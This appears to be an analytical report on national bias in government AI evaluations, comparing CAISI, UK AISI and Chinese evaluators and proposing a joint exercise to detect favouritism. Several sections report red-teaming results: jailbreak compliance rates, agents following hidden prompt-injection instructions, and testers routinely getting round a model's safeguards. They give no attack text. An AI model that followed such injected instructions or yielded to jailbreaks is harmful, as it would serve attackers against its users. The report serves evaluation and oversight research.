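An evaluator's estimate of the lag also depends on which release it counts from. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scores 150.0, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5. Counting from the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which Kimi has just passed, gives a lag of more than eight months. Counting from when a closed model first beat Kimi's score gives five months if that model was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, or slightly more if another model did so earlier. CAISI and AISI both count from the release of the model that performs similarly, while Epoch's method is closer to the second approach.

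These differences overlap, so they shouldn't be added up, but together they are more than enough to explain the four-month gap between the longest and shortest of the three headline estimates. None of that gap can be confidently attributed to nationality. A bias of a month or so could still be there, since an evaluator can move the estimate by two months just by changing the rule for what counts as catching up.

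The agreement on GLM-5.2 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Britain and the United States are allies and may share a bias. A software fault could also affect both institutes' results, since CAISI runs models with Inspect, a testing program that AISI built.

### Choosing the questions

An institute can also favour its home state through what it chooses to measure. The clearest case is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. NIST reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

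The gap between 8% and 94% is so wide that another institute would probably also find a large difference. The comparison of capabilities depends more on which American models CAISI included. One of the four was gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI and so the nearest American equivalent to DeepSeek's models. CAISI published scores for both when it evaluated another Chinese model two months later, and DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only the two on cyberattacks. An official choosing a model to run on the government's own servers would have found this comparison more useful than the one with the best closed model.

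That later evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI also called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description is a matter of judgment, because the score rose from 36.7 to 50.5 on CVE-Bench, a test of cyberattack skills, but stayed at 40 on Cybench, another such test.

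Both evaluations also tested whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. CAISI asks questions on sensitive subjects and calculates the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI found little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI describes a high score as heavy censorship, though a model could agree with the party's claims without refusing to discuss anything.

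NIST's public notice said that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models did, but it didn't give the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives them for V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. iHLS reports that there were 190 questions. If each question counted once, the difference in English would be about five answers.

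Countries have good reason to run such tests. A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that a Chinese model still repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points when it runs on a foreign server, and that companies worldwide are building these models into search engines and office software. The article cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. According to the security company CrowdStrike, also cited in the article, the same model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A small country that uses a foreign model in its schools would have good reason to want this information.

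The objection to CAISI's test is that it looks for only one government's propaganda. American models are unlikely to do badly on a test of Chinese narratives, and neither evaluation measured how often any model repeats the American government's version of events. A Latin American state that relies on foreign evaluators might care more about that. Private testing in the United States has a similar gap. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and the company NewsGuard based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Those questions cover more countries than CAISI's test, but all three are adversaries of the United States.

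CAISI also had to decide which claims are misleading. That is easy for a denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre, but harder for a territorial dispute in which other governments take different sides. The former official also writes that CAISI has found every new Chinese model more aligned with the party than the last. The Kimi K2 results don't support that, since the model's score in Chinese was about the same as a DeepSeek model's from six months earlier. CAISI also expanded the set of questions between the two evaluations and warned readers not to compare the scores. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include the test.

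The 26% is still credible, but CAISI left out the comparison that would have put it in context. Averaging several institutes' results can't correct an omission like this if none of the others made the comparison either. A relying state can make it with few resources, because a test of political answers needs only some well-chosen questions, a few people who know the history, and access to the model. It could draw the questions from disputes in its own region and put them to both American and Chinese models.

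### Choosing the models

The former official also complains that AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and describes this as part of a wider habit of giving China a free pass. According to the article, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from AISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes that assessment as a joint evaluation with CAISI.

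AISI's own statements partly support the claim about publications. It describes its July 2026 post on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro as its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail on cyberattacks. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023 and had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies. An earlier research paper could still have included a Chinese model among several others.

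The evidence gives less support to the charge that AISI gave Chinese models a free pass. AISI says it tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 and found them 6 to 10 months behind. Chinese companies made many of the strongest open-weight models of that period, so AISI was presumably testing Chinese models well before it published anything about them. States that rely on AISI saw no results from those tests until July 2026, when AISI mentioned the 6 to 10 month range in passing.

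AISI also had an innocent reason to concentrate on American models, since they were the most capable. CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, by the former official's count, while keeping most of its work on American models private. So from the end of September 2025 until July 2026, a relying state that read both institutes' publications would have learned about American models mainly from the British and about Chinese models mainly from the Americans. This gave the state better coverage than either institute offers alone, but left very few models on which anyone could compare the two governments' verdicts. The best evidence on national bias therefore consists of one row for each institute in the table above.

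Even a report that suits the home state can arrive late. The former official saw the American institute test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, then saw the results sit in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. CAISI published its evaluation of R1 and its successors on 30 September. Indecision is a more likely explanation than strategic withholding, since the findings were unflattering to a Chinese company, but states that relied on the institute still got them late.

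### What Chinese evaluators find

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a platform in 2025 that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It runs public benchmarks and combines the results into a risk index for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. A model scores as riskier if it is more capable of causing harm and has weaker safeguards.

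The first results favoured two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that their GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. For three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, risk rose early and then fell in three of the areas, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk. Loss-of-control risk also rose sharply for the Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI. Concordia also tried 31 ways of getting around safeguards, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

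The top of Concordia's ranking agrees with Western findings. CAISI also found American models much harder to misuse than DeepSeek's. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), for which an American non-profit has outside reviewers grade companies' safety practices, no Chinese company was among the top three. Concordia's agreement is stronger evidence than another American report would be, because a Chinese organisation that wanted to please its government or local industry would have had little reason to reach this conclusion.

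Concordia's findings differ from CAISI's lower down the ranking. Concordia found that the most capable models were mostly closed, but that open-weight models were on average about as capable and safe as closed ones. CAISI's reports make open-weight models look much worse, partly because they compare a few Chinese models with the best American ones. Both accounts could be accurate, since Concordia's average over 15 developers includes many weak closed models.

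Concordia and CAISI both used Cybench. Concordia's highest score for any model was 40, while CAISI reported 73.5 for GPT-5. Concordia tested GPT-5 on at least some of its benchmarks. If Cybench was one of them, the model scored at least 33 points lower in Beijing than in the United States.

A low score for cyberattack skills makes a model look safer as well as weaker, so Concordia's low score for GPT-5 is weak evidence that it held the American model back. The evaluators more likely used different tools, allowed different numbers of attempts or handled refusals differently. Such differences can shift scores by several times the 6-point national bias in the earlier examples, so a relying state should ask about them before it suspects anyone's motives.

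Concordia also has ties to a developer. It calls itself an independent social enterprise, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists both its staff and Z.ai's as contributors. Readers should therefore be more careful with Concordia's findings on Z.ai's GLM models than with its findings on Claude, although working with a developer doesn't mean favouring it, and the 2025 results came out a year before the framework. Concordia may also agree with Western evaluators partly because it uses Western benchmarks. Cybench and several of its other tests come from American researchers, so any fault in them would affect both sides' results.

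China's state-backed laboratories test for many of the same dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own set of tests the same month. As one would expect from a laboratory in China, the Shanghai list has no counterpart to CAISI's test of party narratives. CAISI has the same kind of gap, because it does not test for American narratives.

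### Evaluators outside government

Concordia and Epoch are useful to a state that relies on foreign evaluators because no government has to approve their results before publication. They can also check an institute's findings on models that anyone can test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed closed models by 6–7 months on cyberattacks in October 2026. That is near the upper end of AISI's range for the two earlier models, which gives officials some reason to think that neither government institute had badly misjudged the gap.

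Outside evaluators are less help with unreleased models, which they can usually test only if the developer invites them. Epoch notes that its index leaves out models without enough public results, and that the leading companies sometimes keep their most capable systems to themselves. Epoch therefore measures the lag between released models, and the true lag may be longer.

These reports also draw on fewer independent sources than their number suggests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but the figure comes from external data. The LessWrong analysis gets almost all its scores from Epoch's database, and yaroslavvb uses scores from Artificial Analysis. An official who averaged all of these with Epoch's own estimate would count some tests two or three times. It is safer to trace each figure to whoever ran the models, then count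 those evaluators.

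## What have the Network's joint exercises measured, and can they expose a biased evaluator?

A joint exercise should make it easier to tell national bias from a difference in method, because several institutes test the same models and can look at one another's settings. The Network has run three, to improve testing methods and not to check on its members. Even so, they show how much government testers' results can differ when, as far as anyone knows, nobody is trying to mislead.

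| Exercise | First results | Models | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages | February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore, plus Japan and Australia in one language each |
| Agents, fraud and leaks | July 2025 | two, names withheld | Singapore |
| Agents, cyberattacks | July 2025 | two, names withheld | UK, EU, Australia |

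### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Their experts met weekly and recorded their choices. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so they accepted public benchmarks that were probably too easy for the best models.

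One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, against 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one.

The teams then exchanged their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found two causes. Testers limit how much text a model may produce, and a low limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. Testers also use a program to extract the final answer from the text, and a program written for a different format can mark a correct answer wrong. With these differences fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

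Singapore's original set-up made Llama appear to get 10% of the problems wrong, when the true figure was below 4%. An official who averaged the three original scores would have got 93.7%, whereas the corrected scores average 95.8%. Someone who had seen only the scores might also have suspected Singapore of marking down an American model. With the logs, evaluators could trace the low score to the set-up and remove an error that averaging would only have reduced.

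The institutes also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the passage doesn't contain the answers to some of the questions, so a model that invents an answer loses marks. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | yes | detailed | 82.7 |

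Sharing logs can't close this gap, because nobody made a mistake. The British figure is probably nearer to what a casual user would get, and the American figure nearer to what the model can do with a carefully written prompt. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) suggests reporting the spread of results across prompts. A state that relies on foreign evaluators would find "73 to 83, depending on the prompt" more useful than any one of the three scores.

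The American institute gave an American model the highest score on both tests. If the three institutes had published separate reports, a reader looking for home-state bias would have found what looked like it: a gap in the expected direction, larger than the 6 points used in this report's earlier examples. The American team had spent extra time improving its SQuAD prompts, which explains the score but doesn't quite rule out bias. The exercise tested only one model, so it can't show whether the team would have spent as much time on a French or Chinese one.

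Only the American institute ran a third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had given it worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages. The members agreed that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages

The second exercise followed up on this. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. The United States had helped lead the pilot only months earlier, but it isn't listed for the second or third exercise, and the published accounts don't explain why. UK AISI (2026) still counts it as a member of the Network.

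The institutes put 699 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France's Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Each institute translated the prompts and scored the answers for one to three languages.

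*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over the languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though both models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably.

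A third AI model also scored every answer, and in six of the ten languages its verdicts differed from those of human scorers more than 5% of the time. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Often the model rated an answer as safe because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful advice. Kenyan staff found that the model had missed a refusal beginning "Samahani, siwezi", Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". Canadian staff found that it failed a Farsi ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan name and illegal ammunition, but passed an English one about a gunslinger called Caleb.

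Errors like these don't affect all models equally. For one set of 400 prompts in Japanese, Japan's institute published a full count of how its staff and the judge model scored each answer:

| | Passed by staff | Passed by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 92.5% | 97% |

The judge model never failed an answer that the staff had passed, so it was only more lenient. Model 1 gave more bad answers and so gained more from the leniency, which shrank its deficit from about 13 points to 7.5. An institute that wanted to help Model 1 could leave the scoring to the judge model. This would look normal, since automated scoring is cheap and common, and CAISI used it in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2.

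Human scorers can also disagree for national reasons, even when they have no wish to help a company. Canada's scorer judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt asked for help in misusing T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so there was no copyright to infringe there. French and English scorers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French scorer thought they were detailed enough to act on. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts.

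Vij and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, leaving up to a fifth that came from the scorers.

In this exercise, France was the obvious member to check for favouring its own country's model, since Mistral is French and France's institute scored the French answers. Japan's team reported that the scorers could also see which model had written each answer, and recommended hiding this in future. The French chapter gives no sign of favouritism. It puts both models above 90% on two of the three sets of prompts, and finds that on average each did about as well in French as in English.

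But the main results identify the models only as A and B, so readers can't check whether France scored Mistral more generously than the other institutes did. Even with the names, this would be hard to check, because only France scored the French answers. If Mistral had done unusually well in French, the reason could have been generous scoring or that a French company had trained its model on a lot of good French.

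Withholding the models' names gives less protection here than it seems to. The prompts are public, both models are free to download, and there are only two ways to match them to the letters. A university could probably work out which model is which by rerunning some of the prompts.

Japan and Australia came closest to checking another institute's work. Each reran the tests in one language, with Singapore's settings but a slightly different computing set-up. Japan found that attacks hidden in prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23%. Readers can't easily use these figures to check Singapore's, because Japan's chapter doesn't present the two sets together and labels the models 1 and 2, while the main report labels them A and B.

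### Agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The Network published the first results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

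One half of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran two models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In 93 of the tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as apply for an official document under a false identity. In 38, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the other 25, the request was innocent but either vague or risky in a way the agent should notice, such as a request to post text containing a password. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The agents' tools were simulated.

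Averaged across the languages, Model A handled about 46% of the tasks safely and Model B about 23%. An agent could fail by doing harm, refusing an innocent request or being unable to finish it, so these figures mix safety with competence. Canadian staff saw this in Farsi, where the models often started on a harmful task but then couldn't use the tools. The staff expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

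Two judge models also scored the agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their average rates of disagreement with human scorers were about 23% and 28%. The main report gives a range of 15–41% across languages, but some of the chapters on individual languages give higher figures. In Mandarin, one judge disagreed with human scorers on 45% of the fraud tasks and 65% of the leak tasks, which is inconsistent with a maximum of 41% unless the institutes calculated disagreement differently.

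The English results are the most useful for spotting bias, because staff from more than one country scored the same transcripts. Australia's chapter gives English pass rates that add up to the main report's totals, so they are probably Singapore's scores. Japan's staff scored the English transcripts themselves. The table compares the two sets of scores in per cent, and its last row is calculated from the others.

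| Tasks | Number | A, main scores | A, Japan | B, main scores | B, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 64 | 56 | 58 | 44 | 44 |
| Harmful request, leak | 29 | 34 | 31 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden instruction, fraud | 13 | 31 | 31 | 23 | 15 |
| Hidden instruction, leak | 25 | 84 | 84 | 4 | 4 |
| Innocent request, leak | 25 | 72 | 68 | 12 | 28 |
| All | 156 | 57 | 56 | 24 | 26 |

The two sets of human scores were within about 2 points of each other over the whole test for both models. The 16-point gap on innocent requests comes from only four tasks. Some disagreements may have cancelled out, so the scorers probably differed on more individual tasks than the totals suggest.

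Japan also reported how a judge model scored the same English transcripts. The judge gave Model A an overall pass rate of 56%, the same as Japan's staff did, but only because its errors offset each other. It passed too many of the harmful requests and failed far too many of the tasks with hidden instructions. Model B's pass rate rose from 26% with the staff's scoring to 46% with the judge's. Changing the scorer therefore cut Model A's lead from 30 points to 10, a much bigger shift than any in the pilot.

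Because the models' names are withheld, readers can't tell whether the French results are a reason to suspect bias. Model B did better in French than in any other language, passing 35% of the tasks, against 24% in English. A government institute scored the French answers, and its country has its own AI developer. The result would be worth looking into if Model B were French, but there would be little reason to suspect anything if it were American or Chinese. Language support doesn't by itself explain the French score, since the developer says the model also supports English and Hindi, and it passed only 26% of the tasks in Hindi.

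### Three institutes, the same settings

The other half of the third exercise covered cyberattacks. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built, so American work went into the exercise even though the United States isn't listed as a participant.

The three institutes started from the same settings, giving each model ten attempts at every puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. The changes mostly had very little effect, although the pilot had given reason to expect big ones. Different prompts made no significant difference to the success rate. Neither did removing one of the model's tools, because the models found ways to work without it. Doubling the token limit solved almost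 no extra puzzles.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model's scores. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures tried, while Model F's hardly changed. So an institute that tests both models at the same temperature could appear fair and still put one at a disadvantage.

In the detailed analysis, Model E gets worse at high temperatures, but the key findings and UK AISI's public summary mistakenly attribute this to Model F. Letters are easy to mix up, and if the models had been named, someone who had used them might have noticed the error.

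The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which spoiled four of the ten attempts examined. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Any institute that used the puzzles unchanged would have shared this bias, but reading the transcripts revealed it.

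Seah and colleagues report results by model and by benchmark, but not by institute. Because all three institutes began with the same settings, separate results for each would have given the cleanest comparison of government testers so far.

The Network doesn't seem to have run another joint exercise since. AISI says the Network has refocused on the science behind evaluation, and in 2026 the Network turned to written guidance such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Britain and the United States have tested named models together, but outside these exercises.

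### How small a bias could they have revealed?

In the pilot, honest differences in method changed scores by 6.5 points on one benchmark and 9.4 on the other. Nobody could have distinguished a national bias of 6 points from these differences. An institute accused of bias could also have attributed its scores to its prompts or token limit, and nobody could have proved it wrong.

Sharing settings and logs makes a biased evaluator much easier to detect. After the corrections, Singapore and the United States, which had used the same worked examples, were 0.2 points apart on GSM8K. A bias of 2 or 3 points would have stood out. Harder tests are unlikely to produce such close agreement, because GSM8K was almost too easy, which pushes every score towards the top.

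Fixing the settings, however, removes most of an institute's chances to be biased. The most likely way for a tester to favour a home model is to work harder on its prompts, which isn't possible when everyone has to use the same prompt. So an exercise with fixed settings that finds no bias shows that the institutes can run a test competently, but not what they do when they make all the choices and write the reports themselves.

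The exercises after the pilot had a more basic problem because they didn't include the American institute, the one that relying states most need to check. For the most part, a single institute also ran the models.

Withholding names can be reasonable, because developers may complain less about a bad score and institutes may be more willing to admit mistakes. But the pilot named both the model and the institutes, and Singapore let the Network publish its faulty 89.9% next to the corrected figure and doesn't seem to have suffered for it.

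### An exercise designed to find bias

An exercise that could expose a biased evaluator would need models from several countries, so that the institutes could use the same calculation as the researchers who study sports judges:

*favouritism = (home institute's score − outside institute's score, for the home model) − (the same difference, for a foreign model)*

On SQuAD, the American institute scored Llama 9.4 points higher than the British institute did. Suppose both had also tested a Chinese model. If the American institute had scored that model 9.4 points higher too, we would find no favouritism and conclude that the Americans write better prompts for every model. If it had scored the Chinese model only 3.4 points higher, Llama, an American model, would have had a 6-point advantage that needed explaining.

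The subtraction removes a difference in method only if it affects both models equally, and many don't. If one institute had used Japan's human scorers and another the judge model, the formula would have shown 20 points of favouritism between Models A and B even if neither institute was biased. Different temperature settings could have a similar effect with Models E and F. The institutes should therefore agree on settings beforehand and register them, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. The pilot's participants discussed registering their plans in this way.

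To get round the drawback of fixed settings, the institutes could test each model twice. In the first round, everyone would use the registered settings. In the second, each institute would have, say, forty staff hours per model to get the best score it could, and would record how it used them. The institutes would then compare how much each model improved between rounds. If the American institute raised American models by 9 points and Chinese ones by 3, while Singapore's raised both by 6, the Americans would be getting more out of their own country's models. They may just know those models better, but a state relying on their results would have the same reason to correct for the difference as if they were biased.

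Scorers should not know which model wrote an answer. But models sometimes mention their own names or have a recognisable style, so each institute should also rescore a sample of the others' transcripts. In the third exercise, two teams scoring the same English transcripts came within about 2 points of each other overall. If an institute's scores matched everyone else's on foreign models but were 6 points higher than theirs on its own country's models, the gap would be hard to explain as ordinary disagreement.

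Repeating each task makes bias much easier to detect. On Intercode, each model had mixed results on about half of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. If half of an exercise's 156 tasks were a coin toss for the model and the rest always turned out the same way, one attempt per task would leave each institute's score uncertain by about 2.8 points and the favouritism figure by about 5.7. A 6-point bias would then be hard to distinguish from chance. With ten attempts per task, the favouritism figure's uncertainty would fall to 1.8 points, and the same bias would be obvious.

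The earlier estimate that a relying state would need sixteen models assumed that the noise in each result was independent. In a joint exercise, the institutes use the same tasks, so an unusually hard set affects all their results alike and cancels out in the comparison. In principle, one home model and one foreign model would then be enough. In practice, at least three of each would be wise, because a single odd result might come from a quirk of one model, such as Model E's trouble with high temperatures.

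Finally, each institute would have to publish its results under its own name rather than in a pooled average, and identify the models tested.

If the models are open-weight, none of this needs a developer's permission, and suitable ones exist from the United States, China and France. Getting the institutes to agree is harder. An exercise with six models, four institutes and two rounds would take 48 full test runs. In the cyberattack tests, the models took so long that the institutes had time for only two alternative prompts. Governments also have little to gain from an exercise that might embarrass them, and China, whose testers would be the most useful to include, isn't a member of the Network.

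Even a well-designed exercise could miss an institute's usual bias. Ski-jumping judges restrained themselves when bias could lose them an Olympic place, and an institute that knew others would rescore its work would probably be just as careful. It might become biased again in its own reports. The exercise would also cover only models that anyone can download, while relying states are often most worried about tests of closed models before release.

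A state without the computing power to run the models could still take part as a scorer. In the third exercise, Kenya's institute scored 312 Kiswahili transcripts that Singapore had produced, 156 for each model. If Kenya had scored the same number of transcripts from American and Chinese institutes, with the models' names removed, it could have checked both sides' scoring without running any tests itself.

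## What changes when two institutes assess a named model together?

Readers of the Network's later exercises couldn't match the scores to particular models, so no ministry could use them to choose a model. A joint assessment is more useful for this because two or more institutes name the model and publish what they found. The American and British institutes have published three joint assessments, two in late 2024 and one in July 2026.

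### The tests of late 2024

The first assessment covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, but the way the institutes shared the work is still instructive.

US AISI and UK AISI mostly divided the work of testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" and credits each result to one institute. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks and calls the testing parallel.

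| Subject | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | public multiple-choice questions | results not published |
| Cyberattacks | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | public tasks | private tasks |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | public jailbreaks | public and private jailbreaks |

Staff at the two institutes discussed methods and helped interpret each other's findings, but it would have been a stronger check if both had scored the same tasks. The American half of the assessment is easier for outsiders to verify, because anyone can download the public tasks and run them on a model once it is on sale.

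The two teams' findings came closest to confirming each other on safeguards. The teams used different collections of jailbreaks, and both found that they could routinely get round the protections in the version of Claude they tested. The American institute published this result even though it was unflattering to an American company.

The institutes got opposite results for o1 on cyberattacks. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved at least once in ten attempts, from the results sections of the o1 technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

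| Challenges | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 35% |
| British, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| British, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |

Favouring the home state can't explain the disagreement, because both models are American. Chance probably explains a good deal of it. The American scores each have a standard error of about 8 points, and the British gap at apprentice level amounts to little more than one challenge out of 13. The British institute treated o1 as level with the best earlier models, within the margin of error. The choice of tasks matters too. The American tests included three challenges that only o1 solved, all in cryptography. It solved one on every attempt, another on three attempts out of ten and the third only once.

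The shared summary in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes o1 as largely on par with the other models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, but someone who read only that sentence wouldn't know that the two governments' tests ranked o1 and Claude in opposite orders. Readers can see this because the institutes also published their own figures.

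Two institutes can put their names on a document without anyone having checked all of it. The technical report's opening summary of the cyber results gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, which would tie it with Claude, but the detailed results and the web summary both give 36%.

A joint test can also have a bias that both institutes share. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that they had tuned their testing software particularly for Anthropic's models, which could produce arbitrary differences from OpenAI's models. Their reason was a good one, to avoid underestimating the new model. They had the opposite problem with the early version of o1, which often made mistakes when using tools, so staff had to adapt their software to help it recover.

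Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes access for a limited time, and the institutes sent them findings before the models went on sale. Anthropic had its results at least four weeks before the public did, and OpenAI at least 13 days. This gives a company time to fix a problem or to argue with the testers. A state that relied on foreign evaluators but wasn't part of the arrangement learned nothing until its citizens could already use the model.

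Experts from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read transcripts of the cyber tests on o1 and commented on the model's strengths. Few people are better qualified to do this, but the National Security Agency also spies on foreign computer networks, so it might have the same motive to stay silent as the invented intelligence service that kept the power station flaws secret. There is no sign that it suppressed anything about o1.

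The British institute withheld its biology results, and both reports state that it was "not publishing its findings" on biology at that time. It may have been worried about helping people make weapons. The American results didn't fill the gap, because the biology questions tested practical research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. Still, readers knew that British findings existed and could ask for them. They might never have known if the American institute had published alone.

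### Kimi K3

The next joint assessment appears to have come 19 months later, judging from UK AISI's list of publications. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattack skills.

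| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in simulated network attack (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever taking full control of its target. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

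The institutes call these results preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the confidence interval is wider than for other models. They don't give the interval's size in the text, but as a rough limit for the ExploitBench score, the 95% interval around 32% could be as wide as 14 points either way with 41 independent tasks. The 44-point gap to the American models is far too large to be chance. The 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less secure on its own, but the network test supports it. The result of one completed attack in ten attempts is even less precise, since the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

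The simulated network was also easier than a real one. It had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms.

This assessment is also limited because the institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, as CAISI had done in the capability tests for its GLM-5.2 assessment. A police force that wants to know what local criminals could do with each model needs the American models' scores with safeguards on, which the assessment doesn't include. However, anyone with enough computing power to run Kimi K3's weights can get the capability behind its 32% score.

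Readers also can't tell which American models the institutes used. Shen (2026) described them as "top, unnamed US models" in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The 2024 reports identified the exact version of every comparison model. Without names, a university could repeat the test on Kimi K3 but couldn't be sure it was comparing the results with those of the same American models.

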